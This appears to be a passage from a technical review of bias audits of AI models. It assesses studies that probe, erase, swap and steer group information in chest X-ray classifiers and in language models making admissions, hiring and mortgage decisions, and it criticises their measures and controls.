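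The second limit is that AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. If a model added the same amount to every Black patient's score, the ranking among Black patients would not change, but more of them would cross the threshold for a positive diagnosis. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. AUC did not differ significantly by race in any of them, but false positive rates did in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median difference at the first hospital was 12 extra false positives per 100 X-rays without the disease.

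Classifiers built on a network with random weights showed the same pattern. The results from Stanford show that such a network still passes on some information about race, so race could have contributed. But unequal error rates do not require a network that has learned to represent race well.

### Telling a shortcut from a symptom

If removing an attribute reduces accuracy, the auditor still has to find out why. Glaucoma becomes more common with age, and both glaucoma and ageing change the optic disc, the point where the optic nerve leaves the eye. A model might flag older-looking eyes because older people more often have glaucoma. Or the signs of the disease might resemble signs of ageing so closely that removing information about age also removes some information about the disease.

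In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Sharma (2026) separates these explanations by pairing each patient who has the disease with a healthy patient of the same sex and nearly the same age, so age no longer predicts the diagnosis. If removing age still hurts a classifier trained on these pairs, the signs of disease and ageing must overlap; if not, the original classifier was exploiting the age difference between ill and healthy patients.

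In one small set of retinal photographs, where the healthy patients were younger, removing age and sex lowered the AUC of three models by between 0.03 and 0.09. The drop disappeared after matching on age, although the classifiers could still detect glaucoma. For an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, a small drop remained after matching on age alone and looked like real biology, but it disappeared once Sharma matched on sex too. No test that matched on both showed a remaining drop above 0.005, the smallest effect the method could resolve.

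Sharma treats any such shortcut as a fairness problem because a healthy older patient is more likely to get a false alarm. That seems too strict for age, which doctors also consider when they judge the risk of glaucoma. Using age improves diagnosis if the relationship between age and disease holds among the patients they see. Using age is much harder to defend when the relationship comes from how the training data was assembled, as it partly did in the retinal photographs.

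### When a positive probe should worry an auditor

For a lender, the main warning sign is that the model encodes a group attribute that also predicted the outcome in its training data. If a model was trained on past loan decisions in which Black applicants were denied more often, information about race would have helped it reproduce those decisions. It could then be worth comparing two versions of that model by how strongly they encode race, especially if the lender plans to use one in a new region. There is less reason for suspicion when a general-purpose language model encodes race because its training text describes people.

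Lenders also cannot rely on the medical defence that an attribute is relevant. There may be good reason for a radiology model to respond to signs of heart failure, but US lenders may not use race even if it would help to predict default.

In either case, the next test has to use the model that makes the decisions, including its own final layers. The auditor removes or changes the group information and counts how many decisions change for each group at the threshold the lender uses. For comparison, the auditor repeats the count after making changes of the same size in random directions. The mortgage experiment described below does this test by adding group information instead of removing it.

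If the removal changes decisions more than removing random directions does, the model uses some of the information the auditor removed. Comparing matched applicants can help establish whether that information was race or a correlate such as postcode. If decisions don't change, the conclusion depends on how thorough the removal was. After Kim and colleagues removed everything a linear model could use to predict race, a small neural network could still predict race from the remaining features with an AUC of 0.91.

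## Swapping and removing group information in admissions and hiring decisions

Changing the name on an application can change every activation from the name onwards. An auditor can intervene more narrowly by leaving the application as written and changing only the part of the model's activations that seems to carry the group signal. Any change in the decision must then come from the altered part.

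### Invented applicants and two small models

Nguyen and Tan (2025) wrote an admissions task and a hiring task for *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. In the admissions task, the model decides whether one of 20 American universities should admit an applicant, given the applicant's grade average and number of student clubs and strong recommendation letters. In the hiring task, it considers candidates for one of 40 jobs, given their experience, highest degree and referrals. The only sign of race is a name from lists of 100 Asian, Black, Latino and White names.

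They tested Google's Gemma 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. They wanted a bias to study, so they looked for prompts on which the models treated the groups differently. The gaps therefore do not show how biased these models usually are.

The paper reports the gap between White and Black applicants in Gemma's admissions in three ways. The abstract says Gemma admits 26% more White applicants than Black ones, which is a relative difference. The text also gives a 15% discrepancy, apparently in percentage points. A results table lists admission rates of 62.0% for White applicants and 49.75% for Black applicants, a gap of about 12 percentage points, or 25% in relative terms. Reading the 26% as percentage points would make the gap seem about twice as large as it is.

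To measure bias within individual files, Nguyen and Tan ran each file with a name from each of the four groups. A file scores 0 if all four names get the same answer, 43 if one name gets a different answer from the other three, and 50 if the names split evenly. The average over all files is the BiasScore. Gemma's BiasScore in admissions was 13.5, so the name must have changed the decision in 27% to 31% of files.

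Instructions against bias did not help. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its BiasScore in admissions to 19.6 and lowered the admission rate by 25 points. Another instruction made it reject everyone, which gives a perfect BiasScore of 0. The score is therefore meaningful only when reported with the acceptance rate.

### Learning which part of an activation to swap

In one of Nguyen and Tan's examples, Scott applies to Harvard with a grade average of 3.46, eight clubs and two strong letters. Gemma admits him, but rejects the same file under the name Deandre. Nguyen and Tan wanted to produce that reversal by changing Gemma's activations instead of the name. They used activations from the file of a different applicant named Deandre, who has an average of 1.61, no clubs and one letter. Copying his whole activation into Scott's run would also copy the information about his weak grades.

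Distributed alignment search, a method from earlier interpretability research, looks for a smaller part to copy. This part is a subspace, meaning a set of directions within the activation. If *H*(*t*) is the activation for Scott's file (the target) and *H*(*s*) is the activation for Deandre's (the source), the swap produces

*H*′ = *P*⊥*H*(*t*) + *PH*(*s*)

The matrix *P* keeps only the part of an activation that lies in the subspace, and *P*⊥ keeps everything else. The new activation combines Deandre's values inside the subspace with Scott's values outside it.

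To find the subspace, the researchers started with an arbitrary one, made the swap, and let the model finish. They compared its answer with the one it gives when the name in Scott's file is changed to Deandre. Training then adjusted the subspace, but not the model's weights, to make the two answers agree. For Gemma, this used about 2,000 pairs of files. The final subspace had 500 of the 2,048 dimensions in Gemma's activations, and 1,000 of the 3,072 in Llama's.

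Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new pairs on which the swap gives the same answer as changing the name. Guessing would score about 50%. Gemma reached 85% in admissions, at layer 10, and 84% in hiring, at layer 12, both at the last token of the prompt. The paper reports Llama's best score as 72% in one passage and 74% in another. In Gemma's admissions task, accuracy was about 54% at layer 5 and rose quickly after that, which suggests that most of the name's influence reaches the last token between layers 5 and 10. For all 20 universities, swapping the learned subspace worked better than swapping the whole activation or a random subspace.

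The swaps show that Gemma uses the information in the subspace, but the training doesn't fully justify calling it a "race subspace." Training optimized the subspace to reproduce the effect of a different name, and a name can convey more than race. Half the names were male and half female, so many swaps changed gender as well as race, and a name can also suggest social class.

### Averaging the subspace, or deleting it

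Nguyen and Tan then tried to remove the bias in two ways. Averaging sets every applicant's value within the subspace to the average over all races. Deletion removes the subspace. The table shows Gemma's acceptance rates in per cent.

| Task and change | BiasScore | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, unchanged | 13.5 | 58.0 | 49.8 | 51.8 | 62.0 |
| Admissions, averaged | 5.8 | 59.5 | 62.8 | 61.8 | 57.5 |
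| Admissions, deleted | 2.6 | 61.3 | 63.8 | 64.5 | 62.3 |
| Hiring, unchanged | 8.6 | 63.8 | 62.0 | 62.3 | 69.5 |
| Hiring, averaged | 5.3 | 66.0 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 66.0 |
| Hiring, deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

According to the paper, averaging reduced Gemma's BiasScore in relative terms by 57% in admissions and 37% in hiring. After averaging, the applicant's name still changed the decision in roughly one in eight admissions files, and White applicants had become the least likely to be admitted.

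Deletion did even better in admissions but made Gemma reject every job candidate. Deleting a random subspace of the same size had the same effect in both tasks, so losing 500 dimensions can break the model regardless of what they encode.

In Llama, averaging lowered the BiasScore in admissions by about a third but failed badly in hiring. The share of Asian candidates that Llama hired fell from 83% to 20%, while the share of White candidates rose from 50% to 85%. Averaging had given all candidates the same value in the subspace, so the new gap must have come from information about the name elsewhere in the model. Nguyen and Tan attribute the weaker results to Llama's weaker representation of race.

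They also tested whether Gemma's subspace from the admissions task worked in three other settings: the hiring task, the admissions task with the file written as a bulleted list instead of sentences, and a setting that stated the applicant's race outright.

| New setting | BiasScore, unchanged | Averaged | Random subspace deleted | Change in acceptance rate after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 | +4 points |
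| Bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | 6.5 | −37 points |
| Race stated | 22.3 | 4.8 | 23.0 | +21 points |

Nguyen and Tan count the transfer to hiring as a success, but it is a qualified one because deleting a random subspace also removed almost half the bias, with a similar change in the acceptance rate. With the bulleted list, averaging left acceptance rates of only 1 to 5%, so the low BiasScore mostly reflects the model rejecting almost all applicants. Nguyen and Tan found it puzzling that subspaces from the list format worked better on sentences than subspaces from sentences worked on the list.

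Gemma had favoured White applicants when only the name suggested their race, but when the file stated race, it admitted 19% of White applicants and 57% of Black ones. Averaging the subspace narrowed this gap, but averaging the entire activation narrowed it almost as much. These results fit the first section's finding from clinical notes that a model can represent stated and implied race differently.

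### Gaps that appear in longer hiring prompts

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) used real CVs and larger models. Karvonen and Marks took 111 IT workers' CVs, added names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White man or woman, and asked the models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. With a short prompt, the racial gaps in four open models averaged no more than 2 percentage points.

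The researchers then added a description of the employer from its public careers page. With Meta's description, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from about 2 points to nearly 12. In GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the racial gaps were 6 to 9 points. Wherever the added context produced a gap, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Removing all language about diversity from Meta's description did not change this.

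Asking the three companies' models to write out their reasoning first mostly eliminated the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the candidate's apparent group. One candidate had spent years in military IT. Claude described those skills as transferable and recommended an interview when the name was Tamika Williams, but treated the military background as a drawback and rejected the candidate when the name was Todd Baker.

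These prompts were more realistic than a bare CV but lacked a detailed job description. A model might rely less on a candidate's name if it had specific requirements to check.

Several studies from 2026 help show how general these gaps are. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used the same CVs to test seven models that wrote out their reasoning, and found gaps of roughly 3 to 5 points in the same directions. But the models sometimes mentioned race. Grok 4.1 Fast discussed one race-related factor in 67.5% of its responses, noting for instance that a candidate was "likely underrepresented minority based on name", while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6%.

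The audit by Gao and colleagues included little about the employer beyond its name and location. It found that ten of 13 models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points, while GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or gender. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) gave three smaller models a modified version of Karvonen and Marks's task and found no significant gap in hiring rates. One of the three, Llama-3-8B, recommended 95% of the candidates, which leaves little room for a gap. Fuentes and Mueller also report that an internal signal of a person's expertise differed between demographic groups. Reducing this signal lowered Gemma-2-9B's hiring rate from 78% to 53%, so the group differences could matter in a setting where outputs respond more strongly to the signal.

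A likely source of the preference for Black and female candidates is post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave acceptably. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, compared ten models before and after this stage, using files that stated each candidate's group. Before post-training, the models chose Black candidates about 2% more often than otherwise identical White ones. Afterwards, they chose them about 10% more often, a 413% increase in the advantage. The advantage for women grew by a similar proportion, but the models also penalised disabled candidates more after post-training.

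Wang and colleagues also compared how much each attribute contributed to the decision at each layer of OLMo-3-32B, an open model, before and after post-training. The change was near zero in early layers and grew in deeper ones, most for race. Karvonen and Marks also edited the activations to remove the gaps, a step that none of these 2026 studies repeats.

### Moving every applicant to a neutral value

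The edit is a form of concept erasure, like the removals in the previous section's BERT and X-ray experiments. *When Is a Cheap Fairness Edit Safe?* (2026) recounts that early versions deleted an estimated bias direction from word vectors. Later ones, such as LEACE, prevent any linear classifier from recovering the erased attribute.

Karvonen and Marks used a variant called affine concept editing. They took their directions from synthetic decision prompts that Tamkin and colleagues had published in 2023, and ran the models on versions about Black and White people. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each group over all tokens, giving *r*₊ and *r*₋. They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that a few highly variable numbers would not dominate. Scaling the result to length 1 gave the direction *u*. The neutral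 value *b* lies halfway between the two groups' average positions along that direction:

*b* = ½(*r*₊·*u* + *r*₋·*u*)

The edit then moves every activation *v* to the neutral value:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v·u* − *b*)*u*

The full edit subtracts a matching term for gender, and Karvonen and Marks applied it at every token and every layer.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, *v* = (3, 1), and the direction being edited is *u* = (0.6, 0.8). The projection of *v* onto *u*, meaning its position along *u*, is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6. If one group's average projection is 2.4 and the other's is −0.4, the neutral value is their midpoint, 1. The activation's projection is 1.6 above that, so the edit subtracts 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.96, 1.28), which leaves (2.04, −0.28). The table compares this edit with deleting the direction and with swapping in the value −1 from an applicant in the other group.

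| Operation | Projection on *u* | Resulting activation |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.6 | (3, 1) |
| Swap | −1 | (0.84, −1.88) |
| Deletion | 0 | (1.44, −1.08) |
| Move to neutral value | 1 | (2.04, −0.28) |

All four activations are at 1.8 along the direction perpendicular to *u*, so any information stored there is preserved. Deletion moves every activation to zero along *u*, which may be far from either group's usual position. In preliminary tests, deletion left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

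Even a linear probe may still be able to detect the group after the edit. LEACE prevents this by making the two groups' average activations identical. In this edit, dividing by the standard deviations generally tilts *u* away from the line between those averages, so some difference between them can remain. Karvonen and Marks only needed the decisions to stop depending on the group.

### What the edit achieved and what it cost

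The next table gives the average interview rate (%) over the four instructions with Meta's description. The last column shows the change in MMLU score, in percentage points. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many academic and professional subjects.

| Model | White, before | Black, before | White, after | Black, after | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 33.9 | 45.5 | 33.2 | 32.7 | −0.10 |
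| Gemma-2 27B | 78.5 | 80.7 | 79.5 | 79.1 | −0.48 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 81.2 | 85.1 | 86.5 | 86.9 | −1.11 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 66.9 | 67.1 | −3.71 |

The racial gap fell below 1 point in every model. Across all their tests, Karvonen and Marks report gaps that were typically under 1% and always under 2.5%. Those figures are averages over the four instructions, so a gap favouring White candidates under one instruction can offset a gap favouring Black candidates under another. Gaps under a single instruction were sometimes larger. For example, the edited Gemma-3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction, a difference of 12 decisions out of 222 for each gender.

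The edit also changed how many candidates got an interview. In Mistral, it lowered the rate for Black candidates to about the rate for White candidates. In Gemma-3 12B, it raised both groups' rates to 67%, well above either group's original rate. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but closing a gap does not require raising both rates, so the edit must also have made Gemma more lenient. An employer would have to adjust the model's threshold afterwards and then measure the gap again.

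With real applicants, removing group information can also increase other kinds of inequality. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) reports an example from Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income from US census records. Making the model's internal representation nearly independent of the group reduced the gap in positive predictions from about 0.40 to 0.04. But the gap in how often those predictions were correct grew from about 0.18 to 0.49, and the model's AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.79. Tests on matched CVs can't reveal this problem, because the two candidates in each pair are equally qualified.

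### Why race directions transferred in one study and not the other

Nguyen and Tan's subspace mostly failed when they changed the layout of a file. Karvonen and Marks's directions worked on real CVs, even though they came from synthetic prompts. The two studies differ in so many ways that their results don't necessarily conflict.

| | Nguyen and Tan | Karvonen and Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 2 to 3 billion parameters | 12 to 27 billion parameters |
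| Source of the directions | One prompt format for one task | Many kinds of synthetic decision |
| Method | Training on the model's decisions | Difference between group averages |
| What the edit changes | 500 or 1,000 dimensions at one layer and token | Two directions at every layer and token |
| Tested on | Another task, layout or cue | CVs of IT workers |
| Measure of bias | Differences within each file | Difference in average interview rates |

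The results could depend heavily on the data used to find the directions. If every training file has the same wording, a large subspace can capture features of that wording along with race, and editing it may then damage the model when the wording changes. Averaging over many kinds of decision tends to cancel such features. Editing every layer could also help, because later layers can otherwise recover the group signal from the name's tokens.

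The measures also matter, because differences in opposite directions cancel out in Karvonen and Marks's interview rates but all count toward the BiasScore. Nguyen and Tan also gave their subspace a more demanding test by trying it on a different task and on stated race, while Karvonen and Marks tested only hiring.

Neither study ran the other's method on its own models, so it is unclear which difference was decisive. A useful experiment would be to compute simple difference directions for Gemma 2B from varied prompts, then test them on Nguyen and Tan's sentences and bulleted lists with both measures of bias.

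### Does a smaller gap prove that race was the cause?

Karvonen and Marks also tested CVs without names, adding one line about membership of a college's alumni technology network. The colleges were historically Black (Howard and Morehouse) or predominantly White and in the same two cities (Georgetown and Emory). Mistral Small 24B and Gemma-3 12B each recommended interviews 7.6 points more often for candidates from the historically Black colleges. In the other two open models, the gap was about 2.5 points. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B favoured the predominantly White colleges by 2.1 points, and the remaining gaps were 1 point or less.

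Models can infer a group from such details, as Chen and Xiao found with de-identified CVs. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash inferred ethnicity partly from languages, and gender partly from hobbies and activities. But the preference here might instead come from a college's prestige, location or academic strengths.

Karvonen and Marks acknowledge this, and consider the edit their best evidence that race was involved. The race direction came from prompts unrelated to these colleges, so if the models had preferred Howard only for the quality of its computing courses, removing it should have made little difference.

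That argument is reasonable, but it depends on the race direction overlapping little with the other possible causes. Suppose a model doesn't use race and prefers Howard only because it associates the alumni network with community leadership. In the two-number example, let the signal for this association be (1, 0), and let the decision depend only on the first number. The signal's projection on *u* is 0.6, so the edit removes 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48) and leaves (0.64, −0.48). The preference for Howard shrinks by 36%, even though the model didn't use race.

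In this simple case, the reduction is the square of the overlap. Removing 90% of an unrelated preference at one layer would require an overlap of about 0.95, meaning the two directions were almost the same. The large reductions in most of the models are therefore evidence for race as the explanation. But Karvonen and Marks edited every layer, each with its own direction, so smaller overlaps could combine to produce a large reduction. Some overlap is likely, since difference directions also pick up correlates of race, as the section on probes explained.

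General disruption is another possible explanation, because deleting a random subspace removed almost half of Gemma's bias in one of Nguyen and Tan's transfer tests. Karvonen and Marks do not report a comparable test with random directions.

An auditor could test these explanations by adding pairs of colleges that differ in prestige but have similar racial associations. If the race edit removes the preference for historically Black colleges but not the preference for prestigious ones, it probably hasn't just made the model less sensitive to colleges in general. Random edits of the same size should leave both preferences largely intact. The auditor could also swap only the race component between otherwise identical Howard and Georgetown CVs. If race drives the preference, the Georgetown candidates should then get more interviews and the Howard candidates fewer.

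## A mortgage experiment with equal approvals and different internals

Tripathy and Buckmann, two Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity, studied a mortgage model that treated applicants with Black-associated and White-associated names alike. They tried to overturn its decisions by adding group information to its activations. The hiring researchers in the previous section had instead started with unequal decisions and edited the models' activations until the gap closed.

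### Equal decisions

The experiment tested Gemma-3-12B on 1,500 matched pairs of mortgage applications. The applicants' names came from two lists, one of 15 names associated with Black Americans and one of 15 associated with White Americans. Incomes ranged from $40,000 to $150,000 and loans from $200,000 to $1 million.

Gemma approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. The name changed the decision in only 22 pairs. Of these, 12 were approved only under the White-associated name and 10 only under the Black-associated name. If each of those pairs had been equally likely to favor either name, a split at least that uneven would occur 83% of the time (p = 0.83). The data also make a true gap of more than about 0.75 percentage points unlikely, at least for these names and this wording.

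Approvals rose with credit score, so Gemma was not answering at random. The two sets of names had equal approval rates, and their decision margins did not differ significantly. Gemma is therefore unlikely to have consistently penalized one set by an amount too small to change decisions.

### How far apart the two versions are inside the model

To compare the model's internal computations, the researchers recorded the residual stream at the last token of every application. For each layer *l*, they subtracted the White-named version's activation from the Black-named version's and averaged the result over all *N* pairs:

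*μ*ˡ = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*h*ˡ for pair *i* with the Black name − *h*ˡ for pair *i* with the White name)

The length of this mean difference vector grew from near zero at the first layer to about 1,200 at the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 at the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that Gemma amplifies the racial signal as it processes the application, then reduces it at the end as a kind of safeguard.

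The difference vector's growth in length is weak support for that account on its own, because residual stream activations usually get longer from layer to layer, as *Control Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows for Gemma 2 2B, a smaller Google model. In the mortgage experiment, the difference vector was about 1% of the length of a typical activation at both layer 24 and layer 46, so it grew roughly in proportion to the activations between those layers.

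The fall at the end may also come from the model's final rescaling step, which shrinks very long vectors regardless of the information they contain. The Transformers software library, which the researchers used, normally reports the last layer's activations after this step.

A longer difference vector does not necessarily have more influence over the output. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between the size of the internal difference and how well steering worked. The researchers therefore had to intervene in the model's internal computations to learn whether the difference between names can affect a mortgage decision.

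### Pushing applications towards the other group

Steering with the difference vector replaces the activation *h* at one layer with

*h*′ = *h* + *dαμ*

The sign *d* is +1 to push an application towards the Black-named average and −1 to push it towards the White-named one. The multiplier *α* sets the strength of the push. The researchers tried *α* values of 5, 10, 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 at every second layer, on a random sample of 100 pairs. Gemma had originally approved 32 of the applications with White-associated names and 31 of those with Black-associated names.

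They planned four tests. The last two columns of the table show the results expected under two simple explanations. Under the first explanation, adding the vector lowers the decision margin and subtracting it raises the margin. Under the second, any large disturbance makes the model more likely to answer B, the letter for denial.

| Test | Applicants | Pushed towards | Vector lowers the margin | Any large push favours B |
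|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White names, approved | Black names | Denials | Denials |
| 2 | Black names, approved | White names | No change | Denials |
| 3 | White names, denied | Black names | No change | No change |
| 4 | Black names, denied | White names | Approvals | No change |

In test 1, steering at layers 18 to 24 with a multiplier of 40 turned nearly all of the 32 approvals into denials. Steering had little effect at early and late layers. Tests 3 and 4 produced few approvals at any layer.

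Test 2 would best separate the two explanations, but Tripathy and Buckmann's description of it is unclear because it mentions only Black-named applicants whom the model had initially denied. They do say in general that steering was much weaker when they reversed both the group and the direction, which suggests few flips in test 2 as well.

They call this pattern an asymmetric bias because they expect a model that treats the groups symmetrically to show similar flip rates in tests 1 and 2. But if adding a vector lowers the margin, subtracting it should raise the margin and leave approved applicants approved. Any vector that influences the answer could therefore produce different flip rates in the two tests.

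Test 4 is the closer mirror image of test 1. Its low flip rate could mean that the vector works in only one direction, or that the denied applications were further from the decision threshold. A change of 2 in the margin overturns an approval at +1.5 but not a denial at −4. Reporting how far the margins moved, as well as how many decisions flipped, would distinguish these possibilities.

Another problem is that A always meant approve and B always meant deny, so the vector might push Gemma towards the letter B without affecting its assessment of the loan. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found an effect of this kind in language tasks. When they changed which label stood for which answer, the unsteered models followed the new scheme, but part of the steering effect stayed with the old label. An auditor could check the mortgage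 result by swapping the letters on half the applications.

### Injecting late-layer vectors into the middle

The vector for the difference between names was longest in the late layers, where steering with it had almost no effect. At a multiplier of 40, the push at layer 46 was about 40% of the activation's size, similar in proportion to the push at layer 24, so a weaker push is unlikely to explain the lack of effect. This suggests that the late-layer vector hardly points towards either answer, as one would expect when the two sets of names get the same decisions.

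Tripathy and Buckmann tested whether that late difference was computational noise or still carried information that could affect a decision. They added the vectors from layers 40, 42, 44 and 46 at layer 24, where Gemma was sensitive to steering. With the vector from layer 46, a multiplier of only 10 turned all 32 approvals into denials. The vectors from layers 44 and 46 flipped a larger share of decisions than layer 24's own vector did at the same multiplier. The researchers conclude that Gemma keeps strengthening a signal relevant to the decision while learning not to use it.

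However, they do not report matching the vectors' lengths, and the size of a push depends on the vector's length as well as its multiplier. The vector from layer 46, with a length of 1,200 and a multiplier of 10, gives a push of 12,000. Layer 24's own vector, with a multiplier of 40, gives a smaller push if its length is under 300. This seems likely, since the researchers describe layer 24 as the point where the difference begins to grow.

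Comparing raw multipliers has misled researchers before. In Wu, Zhao and Chen's *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), larger models in one family at first seemed easier to steer, but the same multiplier produced pushes of very different relative size in different models. After the researchers set each push to a fixed fraction of the activation's length and chose the layer and strength on separate examples, steering still worked in every model, but the trend with model size was no longer significant.

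A very large push can also override the contents of the application. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that as the multiplier grows without limit, a transformer's output comes to depend only on the added vector and not on the prompt. If layer 24's vector had a length of 100, and that was 1% of the activation's length, the activation's length would be about 10,000 and the push of 12,000 would exceed it. It would be unsurprising for a push that large to flip every decision, even if the vector had only a slight tendency towards B.

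Some of the layer 46 vector's effect may also be inherited from layer 24, which weakens the case that the later layers amplify the signal. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the layer 46 vector equals the layer 24 vector plus everything the layers in between contributed to the difference. To test what those layers added, an auditor could subtract the layer 24 vector from the layer 46 vector, rescale the remainder to a standard length, inject it at layer 24, and compare its effect with that of random vectors of the same length.

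### Names from the same group as a placebo

The vector might also reflect only a change of name. To test this, Tripathy and Buckmann built placebo vectors from pairs in which both names were White-associated or both were Black-associated. These vectors were much shorter, both in raw length and relative to the activations, and they flipped far fewer approvals.

An average difference can be short because the individual differences cancel. If two name changes shift an activation by (3, 4) and (−3, −4), each shift has a length of 5, but their average is zero. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) documents this effect in datasets whose individual differences had similar lengths. The lengths of the averages varied widely, depending on how well the individual differences agreed in direction. Names from the same list have no consistent order, so the differences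 between them should mostly cancel. The differences between the two lists did not cancel, which is good evidence that Gemma encodes something that separates the lists. This could be race or a correlate of race, such as the social class that a name suggests.

The weak steering effect of the placebo vectors is harder to interpret because the researchers do not report rescaling them to match the racial vector's length. If a placebo vector is one eighth as long as the racial vector, multiplying it by 40 only makes it as long as the racial vector multiplied by 5. At equal length, it might flip as many decisions, in which case the racial vector would have no special effect on mortgage approvals.

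Equal-length comparisons can favor either side. Shih and colleagues gave models ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, but shuffled the answers so they no longer matched. They then added a vector meant to restore the task and compared the improvement with that from copying in the activations of an unshuffled prompt at every remaining layer.

| Vector added, all of equal length | Llama | Qwen |
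|---|---|---|
| The task's own vector | 82% | 54% |
| Three other meaningful vectors | −32% to 9% | 61% to 67% |
| A random vector | −32% to 9% | 18% |

In Llama, only the intended vector worked. In Qwen, three vectors built for comparison did slightly better than the intended one, so its success there is weak evidence of what it represents. Even random vectors can have some effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random vector shifted OLMo's measured behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths, though the intended vector had a much larger effect.

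For the mortgage test, an auditor would want several controls of the same length as the racial vector: random directions, the rescaled placebos, and differences between names that vary in something other than race, such as how common they are.

### Forty times the ordinary difference

Adding the vector once moves the average White-named application to the position of the average Black-named application. The researchers used at least five times the vector in every test, and the near-total reversal at layers 18 to 24 required forty times the vector.

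Steering often uses large multipliers. In Shih and colleagues' experiments, the vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the natural change between prompts in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When they shrank the vectors to the natural size, the effects fell to 0.7% and 1.7% of the yardstick. Copying in the natural activation at that one layer also had almost no effect. They conclude that steering can change an answer without recreating the state the model would normally be in.

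The mortgage push looks less extreme as a share of the activation's length. Forty copies of a vector 1% as long as the activation add up to about 40% of that length. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), which steers models' moral reasoning, used a push of about 14% and reported that 94.2% of the individual numbers in the activation stayed within three standard deviations of their usual values. This check is useful but weak, because each number can be within its usual range while the combination is one that no real input would produce.

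A better comparison would be with how widely ordinary applications vary along the difference vector. Take the vector's length as one unit, so that the two groups' averages are one unit apart. If applications within each group have a standard deviation of 2 units, a push of 40 units moves an applicant 20 standard deviations, far beyond any real application. If the standard deviation is 15 units, the push is large but not absurd, but something other than the name must then cause most of the variation along the vector. If that were credit quality, steering might flip decisions by making the applicant look like a worse risk.

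The push is so large that the flips are limited evidence about ordinary decisions. Suppose adding the vector once lowers the margin by 0.02 and the effect grows in proportion. Adding it 40 times then lowers the margin by 0.8 and overturns every approval with a smaller margin, even though the real difference between names would almost never change a decision. If the effect does not grow in proportion, we may not be able to infer anything about the result at 1 from the result at 40.

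Gemma might still treat the names differently at layer 24 and cancel the difference later, like the two opposing attention heads in the first section's example. An auditor could test for this by moving every application to the midpoint between the groups along the layer 24 vector, a change of about half a unit on average. This should open a gap in the margins if something later in the model had been compensating. If the margins stayed equal, there would be no sign of cancellation at that point.

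It would also help to show that the change affects what Gemma infers about the applicant. Shih and colleagues ran a similar check on a model they had trained to track a changing state. After they edited the model's internal record of the state, it applied the next step to the edited version in 80% or 91% of cases, depending on the rules of the task, compared with about 2% after control edits. An auditor could ask Gemma about the steered applicant's likely background and credit score. If only the inferred background changed, that would support the racial interpretation, while errors about the credit score would point to general disruption.

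### Two other models

Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B. Both models gave the two sets of names equal approval rates and margins, and the difference vector grew across the layers in both.

In Qwen, steering worked best at later layers and was most effective at changing decisions about applicants with Black-associated names, the reverse of the pattern in Gemma. If most of those changes were from approval to denial, then steering Qwen towards White-associated names makes denial more likely, which would be hard to explain by a shared stereotype of Black borrowers as risky. If most were from denial to approval, the vector would still link Black-associated names with denial, and the difference from Gemma might come from which applications were close to the approval threshold.

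Steering did not reliably flip Llama's answers. At the layers where steering had an effect, A and B together received less than half of the probability, so the model would often have answered something else. Tripathy and Buckmann attribute this to the model's smaller size rather than to robustness. Checking the combined probability of A and B is also important for Gemma and Qwen, because a model that can only answer A or B will appear to make a decision even when steering has badly disrupted it.

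The replications therefore support the claim that decisions can be equal across groups while an internal difference grows, but they give much less support to any general claim about what that difference does.

### Actual and potential discrimination

A lender's model actually discriminates if, on the kinds of application the lender processes, it gives different results to applicants who differ only in their group. It has the potential to discriminate if some change to the prompt, the model or its activations would make it do so.

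Cook and Kazinnik found differences in Mistral 7B's outputs when they stated the applicant's race. At credit scores below 600, the model generally recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants than for White ones, although it was also more confident about approving them. Adding a vector to the activations reduced such gaps by about a third on average across their tests. This intervention altered an existing disparity, whereas Tripathy and Buckmann's steering created one that their output test had not found, so their result is evidence of potential discrimination.

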